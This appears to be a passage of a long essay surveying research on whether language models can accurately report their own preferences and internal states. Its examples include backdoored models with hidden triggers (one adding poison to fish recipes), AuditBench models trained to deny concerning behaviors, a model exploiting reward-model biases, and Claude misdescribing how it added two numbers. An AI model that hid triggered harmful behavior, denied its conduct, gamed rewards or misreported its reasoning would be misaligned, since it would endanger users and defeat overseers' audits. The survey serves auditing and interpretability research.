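In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of behavior, such as risky choices, without describing the behavior in words. They then asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt. Lindsey recounts that a model trained on risky choices described its predisposition in choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking".

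Lindsey argues that models need privileged access to their own internals to do this. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious, pointing out that the training may have taught the models to take risks and, separately, to call themselves risk-seeking, which would be causal bypassing.

Later experiments produced the same effect with very small changes to a model. Atticus Wang and colleagues trained only a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's hidden states, to make the model choose risky options. The model still described itself as risk-seeking. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also found that a single steering vector was enough, and that the learned changes were specific to one domain instead of giving the model a general awareness of its behavior.

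Lindsey takes the steering result as a sign that models partly use an introspective mechanism. The result shows that the choices and the description can share a cause, since the same vector produced both. But a vector that constantly pushes the model towards risk might also make words about risk more likely in any answer, including the model's answers about itself. The model could then describe its tendency correctly without using any information about how it makes choices.

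A constant push would also help explain where these self-descriptions fail. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026), the same research by Wang and colleagues found that models are much worse at describing a behavior that appears only after a narrow trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński worked with several such models, including one that added poisonous ingredients to fish recipes but not to other recipes, and gave harmful advice on other subjects when a prompt mentioned the sea. When they asked it general questions about itself, it never described this behavior correctly. Those questions didn't mention fish or the sea, so whatever the training changed may have been inactive while the model answered.

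Some models' self-descriptions change when later training changes their behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models did. A fixed self-description can't explain this difference, but the ratings could shift without the model assessing its own conduct. A model that has started to give toxic answers to many questions may also give one when asked about itself.

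### Random preferences for condos and refrigerators

"Risk-seeking" is a short answer with few alternatives, and a general push towards risk could produce it. Plunkett and colleagues therefore trained models to have preferences that they could describe only with a set of numbers. They invented choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor choosing between refrigerators. The options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height.

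Each character's choices followed the same kind of weighted sum that Morris and colleagues used for people choosing rental homes. The researchers drew each weight at random between −100 and 100, so a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and did not include the weights in the training data.

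To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character, each in its own conversation, and estimated the weights that best fit these choices. The estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In other conversations, the researchers presented a choice and asked the model to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute without stating its decision, so it couldn't work out the weights from its own choices.

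| Reports compared with the weights that fit the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, choices by the trained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Both by the model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Both by a model also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports hardly correlated with the trained models' choices, so common sense can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. These correlations are still moderate, since at 0.54 the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights GPT-4o used.

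For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned each model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Each test therefore used characters whose weights the model had never seen stated. But part of the improvement may come from learning how to answer. For example, a model that assumes everyone wants a large condo may first need to learn that −80 is an acceptable answer for size.

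Plunkett and colleagues note that the correlations after training are similar to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their studies of people. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on correct answers, while the people had only made the choices. The figure for people is also an average of each person's own correlation, whereas the correlations for models pooled attributes across all the characters.

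Report training also improved the models' reports of preferences they had not been trained to have. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and had the models make each choice without training them toward either option. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reports and choices for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

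This result is more interesting for oversight, because the preferences that worry developers are usually ones they didn't intend to train. But the random weights no longer rule out the possibility that the model uses common sense to estimate its preferences. A model may choose a cereal for Jean Valjean by guessing what he would like, then make the same guess when asked for the weights. To find out whether the trained model knows more about its choices than an outsider, researchers would need to give a different model the same report training and have it estimate the first model's weights.

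Even with random weights, the models may be reporting facts they have stored rather than how they make decisions. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, and Plunkett and colleagues accept it. After training on 50 of Macbeth's choices, a model might learn that Macbeth likes low ceilings, much as a reader learns about a character in a novel. Another model trained on the same choices could learn this too, so an accurate report doesn't require privileged access.

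A report based on a stored fact could still be grounded if the model also used that fact to make its choices. Otherwise, the report would be another case of causal bypassing, which researchers could detect only by examining the network.

### Choices that change before the reports do

Atkinson and colleagues, who include one of the lead researchers on the GPT-4o study, repeated the experiment with open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on choices made by 100 characters, but never on reports. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to each layer, and kept the original weights fixed.

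Models of every size learned to choose according to the intended preferences, with correlations of about 0.9 between the two. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what they did, with correlations below zero between their reports and choices. The researchers can't fully explain this.

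They then adjusted the training of the largest model and compared two of its checkpoints, or saved versions. Between checkpoint 1000 and checkpoint 3000, the correlation between the model's choices and the intended preferences rose only from 0.82 to 0.92, while the correlation between its reports and its choices rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

Before training, all but the smallest model reported their preferences somewhat accurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models used common sense both to choose and to report. That would explain why accuracy was low early in training, when the models' choices had moved to the random preferences but their reports still relied partly on common sense.

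The large drop early in training didn't appear when the researchers let the same model reason in writing before it reported. This suggests that the model already had usable information about its preferences but didn't use it when it had to answer immediately. The evidence comes from one training run, and the researchers didn't establish what the written reasoning contributed.

Google's Gemma 4 models showed a similar gap between choices and reports. In 15 training runs with different settings, only the larger model, with 31 billion parameters, ever combined good choices with accurate reports. In every other run with good choices, the correlation between reports and choices was at most 0.3. Where reports became accurate, they improved at the same time as the choices rather than later. A model can therefore learn to act on a preference without learning to report it, and longer training doesn't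 always close the gap.

### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from the bottom or the top of the network's 64 layers. They recorded where the model's choices and reports stopped matching the intended preferences. At the later checkpoint, this happened five or six layers earlier in the network, which suggests that the model now stored the preferences in earlier layers.

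Which layers add the preference could matter, because information in a forward pass moves from earlier layers to later ones. The layers that turn a preference into a reported number can't use a preference that later layers add. The model may still choose correctly, because a choice between "A" and "B" can depend on information that arrives late.

The researchers tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which reported its preferences inaccurately when they trained adapters on all its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they kept early layers fixed and trained only later ones, the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative, so the improvement didn't come merely from training fewer weights. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers controlled where the model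 could store the preferences. The experiment doesn't explain why longer training moved the preferences to earlier layers in the larger model.

### Whether choices and reports use the same weights

If a report is grounded, the weights that shape the choices should also shape the report. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues froze the two checkpoints' weights and added a very small adapter to each, trained on the choices of one new character. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported its preferences accurately.

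They then used attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They gradually scaled up the small adapter from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for the numbers in reports, which gave two long lists of scores, c and r. The attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between these lists:

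similarity = (c · r) / (|c| × |r|)

It equals 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. On this scale, the averages given earlier were 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

The layer where the adapter contributed most also differed. In the accurate models, it was layer 38 for both choices and reports. In the inaccurate models, it was layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for choices, so their preferences seem to have entered the computation too late for the reports to use them, as we would expect from the layer experiments.

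Attribution scores only estimate the effect of changing the network, so the researchers also changed it directly. They selected the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

A tester can calculate this similarity without understanding the report or knowing whether it is true, which could be useful for claims that nobody can check against behavior. But the scores varied a lot among the accurate models and overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. The method can therefore distinguish the groups, but it can't establish whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues also point out that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that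 gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

Another weakness of the comparison is that every accurate model was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier, so some other difference between the checkpoints could have affected the scores. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing characters within the earlier checkpoint, which reported some of the 100 characters' preferences more accurately than others. Similarity was higher for the characters whose preferences it reported more accurately, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The link between accuracy and shared weights is therefore much less certain when the checkpoint is held constant.

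### Training models to describe what they have learned

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report its own preferences. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single adapter that works on many different models. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behavior, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or downplaying fire risks. They then trained the adapter so that attaching it to any of these copies made the copy describe its learned behavior.

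AuditBench is a collection of models with concerning behaviors that their developers trained them to deny. Of 56 AuditBench models tested with the adapter attached, 50 described their behavior correctly at least once. An AI agent investigating the models identified the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

Larger models gained more from such training. With the adapter, Qwen3 models correctly described new behaviors of familiar kinds 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

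A model can describe what it does without giving the underlying reason. In one case, researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The model described 16 of 52 behaviors that earn high scores with the adapter and two without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to describe one behavior per model, so it may not have learned to identify a common cause.

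Adapters can also produce confident false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the adapter built by Shenoy and colleagues on Qwen3-14B models with seven hidden behaviors. A model that inserted French phrases into its replies described this behavior in response to all 100 sets of questions. A model that switched entirely to French after a hidden trigger never described doing so, and at least 99% of its answers described a behavior it didn't have. An auditor who saw only these answers couldn't tell that they were false.

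Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model. They compare the model's hidden states on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary text, and take the difference as a representation of the learned behavior. They train the adapter to keep this representation active while the model answers questions about itself. Across the seven behaviors and a control, models with the new adapters gave at least one correct description in five attempts for 66% of the questions on average, compared with 39% with the earlier adapter. False descriptions of behavior fell from 59% of all answers to 29%.

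To check that the adapter wasn't just repeating the fine-tuning data, the researchers applied the method to several checkpoints of the French-switching model. Descriptions were correct on no more than 8% of questions while the model was still bad at switching to French, and on more than 50% once it had mostly learned to switch, so they depended on what the model had learned. The result shows that a network contains information about its behavior that it can put into words. It is weaker evidence that the model would find this information unaided, because the researchers extracted the representation themselves and trained the adapter to activate it.

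Adapters trained on many models can also memorize them. In *WaXup* (2026), a standard adapter learned the descriptions of its training models almost perfectly within 300 steps, and its performance on AuditBench then got slightly worse. Creating extra training models by merging the weights of existing ones raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

Developers can also make reports and behavior agree by changing the behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to follow the rules they state for themselves. After this training, an observer who hadn't read the rules predicted the models' behavior with 78.5% accuracy, up from 73.0%, which left less room for the rules to improve predictions. The paper suggests that when a stated rule is vague, training a model to follow it makes the model behave more like a typical well-behaved assistant. The rule then fits the model's behavior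 better but gives an observer little information about that particular model.

### Acting, predicting and explaining in the same model

In the experiments with fictional characters, the models act on a preference and report it, but they don't predict their own choices. When Qwen3 chooses a hotel for Prometheus, its answer is the behavior being studied. The low correlation of 0.25 at the early checkpoint therefore shows that the model's self-explanations matched its behavior poorly, but it doesn't show whether the model could have predicted its choices.

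Other studies measure self-prediction but not explanation. *Me, Myself, and π* trained a model to use particular opening words and asked it only to predict them. Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions with their behavior but didn't score any reasons.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured models' behavior and explanations without training them to have a preference. They asked four families of models to choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a statistical model to earlier choices, then used it to predict new choices and estimate which attribute had contributed most to each.

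The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but its estimate of the most important attribute matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the language model chose between two options but named one of four attributes. Some mismatches may also come from errors in the estimates, especially when two attributes mattered about equally. Training the language model on a known preference would reduce this uncertainty.

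Freedman and Toni also asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the estimate 61.3% of the time. Models were thus no better at identifying the important attribute just after making a choice than when they judged the options separately, which suggests that their explanations drew little on the decision.

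Two other studies come closer to measuring all three abilities. In one, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to predict and explain their own behavior, but the prediction questions were about the effects of edits to the prompt, which is already close to asking for a cause.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues at MIT trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as how its response would change if they removed a hint from the prompt. They took the correct answers from the model's behavior before this training. Although they penalized changes in behavior during the training, the behavior still shifted somewhat. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, even though its training examples described the old behavior.

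Without the penalty, the behavior changed more and the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new. The researchers think a model learns to base explanations on its current behavior only if the training examples stay close enough to that behavior. They also copied hidden states from one prompt to another and found that changes affecting the model's answer tended to affect its explanation in the same way. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 for the model trained without it.

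This is good evidence that training can make explanations depend on the process they describe. But an explanation such as "without the hint, I would answer B" is also a self-prediction, so this design can't test self-explanation separately from self-prediction. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the model would name the hint if asked why it gave its answer.

No published study seems to measure behavior, self-prediction and self-explanation separately for a cause that the experimenters trained into the model. Atkinson and colleagues' checkpoints would be a good starting point for such a study. In a new conversation, a tester could describe two hotels and ask the model whether the hotel it would choose for Prometheus has the larger room. She could compare the answer with the model's actual choice, and compare the weights it reports with the weights that fit its choices. If the early checkpoint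 predicted its choices well but still misreported the weights, it would be a measured case of what the lending model does, predicting every decision correctly while giving a false reason.

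## Evidence from inside the network

A false explanation can pass a behavioral test if it implies the same behavior as the true one. Researchers who look inside the network can sometimes compare an explanation with the computation itself, as Atkinson and colleagues did for preferences they had trained into a model. Other researchers have examined computations that nobody planned, or changed a model's hidden states and tested whether the model could detect the change.

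### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest single case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). This is the method taught in schools, but the network had computed the sum in a different way.

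The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get one ending in 5, much as a person recalls a memorized addition table. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1 at any step.

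Claude's explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the first digit of the answer came from the estimate, not from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but develops its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method. Claude gave the explanation that a person who had been to school would give, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

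This is one of the cases where the explanation misses the cause. Claude could presumably have predicted its answer, since a model that can do the sum can also say it would answer 95, but the researchers didn't test this.

In the same research, one of Claude's explanations did match its computation. Claude had to choose one more symptom to ask about for a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but the network was already representing the condition when it chose the symptom. When the researchers suppressed this representation, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would point to a different illness. Claude had therefore named a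 real cause of its choice, but a doctor would have given the same reason, so the match isn't evidence that Claude examined its own computation.

### How the researchers traced the sum

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Claude's feed-forward layers, built from 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognize. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

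They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and used the results to draw a diagram of the computation, called an attribution graph. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself.

One of these tests used a citation, which doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude was about to write the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the network uses these features to work out last digits.

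The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. The substitute copies Claude imperfectly and doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same kinds of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B, so this way of adding isn't peculiar to Claude. But the false explanation is one reply from one model, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic.

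### Adding a concept to the hidden states

An experimenter can create an internal state in a network and ask the model about it, instead of discovering what the network has done. Jack Lindsey, who led the research on Claude's arithmetic, introduced one such method, concept injection, which Anthropic published in October 2025.

To inject the concept "bread", Lindsey first records the model's hidden state when someone asks it to talk about bread, then subtracts the average hidden state for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that stands for bread. During a new conversation, the experimenter adds it to the hidden states at one layer:

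h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state and α is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. They use the same prompt whether or not they inject a thought.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and wrote a coherent reply. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that keeps writing about the concept could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models in the study claimed to detect one.

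Models failed in several ways. After researchers injected the concept "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make a model ignore the question and write about the concept, or produce nonsense. Even successful replies included claims nobody could check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Detecting an injection is more impressive than naming the injected concept, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway but has no obvious connection with the statement "I detect an injected thought". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing for this reason. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say "yes"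 in general by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found that injections didn't increase the rate of "yes" answers.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it did something. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states for the original sentence, Claude was more likely to say it had meant to say the word. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

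Claude's answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation. But when Claude accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it, as participants in the choice blindness experiments did for choices they hadn't made.

### Modeling oneself and introspecting

Lindsey reserves the term "introspection" for a model's access to its current internal states. An output such as "I would approve this application" describes how the model responds to inputs, which Lindsey calls self-modeling.

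A model can be good at self-modeling without examining the relevant internal state. In Claude, for example, the mechanism that determines whether the model knows about a person or thing seems to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. Claude could therefore correctly predict that it will know an answer without first retrieving it.

Lindsey requires introspective reports to be accurate and grounded, and adds two conditions. The state must affect the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of this tendency, without recognizing anything about itself. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect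 evidence that models meet this last condition, and much of the later dispute is about it.

### Detecting an injection and naming the wrong concept

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have repeated the experiment with open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

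"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's, and was the most common wrong guess for both. The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the experimenters had injected. If the models could partly perceive an injected concept, we would expect more of their wrong guesses to resemble it.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On this view, they name the right concept only when the injection makes them likely to say the word. Three further results support this:

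- When the researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, correct naming improved more than detection did.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in later layers.
- Qwen produced wrong guesses after about 12 words on average, and correct ones later, after about 43 words at one layer.

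They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. A model detects a real anomaly and then makes up what the anomaly was.

Their controls also show that the detection rates include some false claims. In one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its usable replies to a question about having them. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the layers where these two rates differed, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect.

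### Confusing an injection with a strange prompt

An injected model is in an unusual state, so a model that reports injections may only be reporting that something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, the injection and the unusual state always occurred together. Singh and colleagues separated them with a "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it, but did not inject anything into its hidden states.

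When the only options were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported injections in normal trials but often reported them in gaslight trials. With a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

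Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting irregularity in general. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. A model could also be aware of its own state without knowing what caused it, just as a person can notice that she is dizzy without knowing why. The researchers accept this, but they object to the more specific claim that models can tell when someone has interfered with their hidden states.

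### Labels that the text gives away

In another kind of test, models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own hidden states. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each labeled 0 or 1 according to where the model's hidden state for that sentence falls along a particular direction. After seeing enough examples, the model can predict the labels of new sentences, which seems to require access to its hidden states.

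Singh and colleagues found that it doesn't. They trained simple classifiers that saw only the input words, before any layer of the network had processed them. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. They got a similar result for an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about conflicting beliefs, in which a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads evidence that the capital is Rome. The model then has to predict how strongly its hidden states favor each answer. A classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" did as well or better.

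| Model and the belief whose strength it predicts | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, belief from training | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, belief from the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from training | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, belief from the prompt | 42% | 50% |

The classifier may do well because of a simple cue, such as how often each name appears in ordinary text. These results show that success on these tests isn't evidence of privileged access, though they don't prove that the models didn't use their hidden states.

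To remove such clues, Singh and colleagues also created labels from a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The models then did little better than always giving the more common label. This is limited evidence against introspection, because a model might have access to meaningful states but not to arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can report that they are hungry, but nobody expects them to report the combined activity of an arbitrary set of brain cells.

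*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested whether models can control their hidden states when the text gives no clue about the goal. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score without knowing what the score measured, such as how positive its hidden states were. On one set of sentences, the hidden states became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between the scoring conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

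### The demand for second-order representations

A model that detected injections perfectly would still not meet Singh and colleagues' criteria, because they also require second-order representations, meaning that the model represents its own representations. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds some limit. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its hidden states in the right way, but the program wouldn't represent anything about those states.

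Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is like this program, so the researchers ask for two more kinds of evidence. One is an experiment in which a model with second-order representations would behave differently from a model without them. The other is evidence from inside the network that a separate process monitors the rest of it.

This is a demanding standard, and Singh and colleagues don't suggest that Lindsey or the other researchers claimed to have met it. A reliable way to detect unusual hidden states could be useful for oversight whether or not it involves second-order representations. The distinction matters more for understanding how far the ability extends. A mechanism that responds only to unusual hidden states would give no information about an ordinary loan decision, where the hidden states are normal for that model.

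### The circuit behind a detection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes".

The researchers tested this by returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured how often the model could name the concept when they began its reply with a claim to have detected one. That rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting an injection and naming the concept are largely separate.

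The circuit also does more than respond to a push towards "yes". For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state and subtracting it each led the model to report an injection. If detection depended on moving the hidden state in one particular direction, at most one of these changes should have triggered it.

Gemma acquires this ability after pretraining. The pretrained model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false claims nearly disappeared after developers trained the model to prefer the better response in each pair. This kind of training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's hidden states linked to refusing requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A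 model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it can't do so.

The circuit is evidence that detection isn't a trivial side effect of the injected vector, but it doesn't establish that the model has second-order representations. Many of the gates are also active when the model gives ordinary negative answers, so they don't seem to be specialized for monitoring the model itself. A gaslight prompt might suppress the same gates, which would explain why models confuse the two conditions.

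Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting anomalies is not an alternative to introspection. They argue that a model has introspective access to an internal change if it correctly reports the change while the text stays the same, and the report isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. As with self-simulation, part of the disagreement is about what to call the ability.

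In a harder task, they injected a concept at one of ten words in the prompt and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma chose the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary concepts, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. When they wrote the concept's name at a position instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked that position, so an odd word in the text was not enough to produce the effect. This partly reduces the worry about strange prompts.

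Zou and colleagues traced these reports to two small sets of attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. One set affects whether the model reports a change, and the other affects which position it names. The researchers combined the first set's activity from an injection at one position with the second set's activity from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the second set in 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the first set in 3% to 5%.

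Changing particular internal signals changed the reports in predictable ways, which is strong evidence that the reports are grounded. But a program that prints "my activations were altered" could also print the position of the largest hidden state, so neither report requires second-order representations.

### Training models to describe their own computations

Models may be able to report only a small part of what happens inside them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that a limited set of representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is not (summarized in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). If Claude's features for addition lie outside this set, that would help explain why it described the school method.

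Training might widen what a model can describe. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. For the main task, they inserted a direction from Llama's hidden states into the prompt as if it were a word, and the model had to describe what kind of text activates that direction. For example, "city names" is a good description of a direction that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods.

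The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and several other models on the same task to test whether a model explains itself better than another model explains it. They scored descriptions of new features by their similarity to reference descriptions. They scored descriptions of whole hidden states, which the models hadn't seen in training, by how well a simulator could predict the network's activity from the descriptions. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

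| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pretrained translation step | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

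The small Llama model described itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama 70B described it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But closely related models described it about as well. Llama 70B also improved greatly when the researchers trained a step to translate the small model's hidden states into the larger model's format. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from having similar hidden states, and Li and colleagues also found that models explain similar models better. Song, Mahowald and Hu made the same point about self-prediction.

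*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), however, defines privileged access as an advantage over analysis of a model's external behavior. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the outsiders received the same internal directions as Llama. Llama could tie with a closely related model that has those directions and still have an advantage over someone who can only read Llama's answers.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of replacing part of a hidden state or removing a hint from the prompt, and again found that models predicted these effects better for themselves than for other models. The models' answers about themselves, like the answers in *Introspective Coupling*, are both self-predictions and explanations.

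The trained model also describes its original version rather than itself, because fine-tuning changes the network. In the main task, the researchers choose the direction that the model has to describe. A model trained this way might correctly describe the feature for adding 6 and 9 if someone pointed it out. To explain how it got 95, the model would also have to find that feature among millions and recognize that the feature had contributed to the answer.

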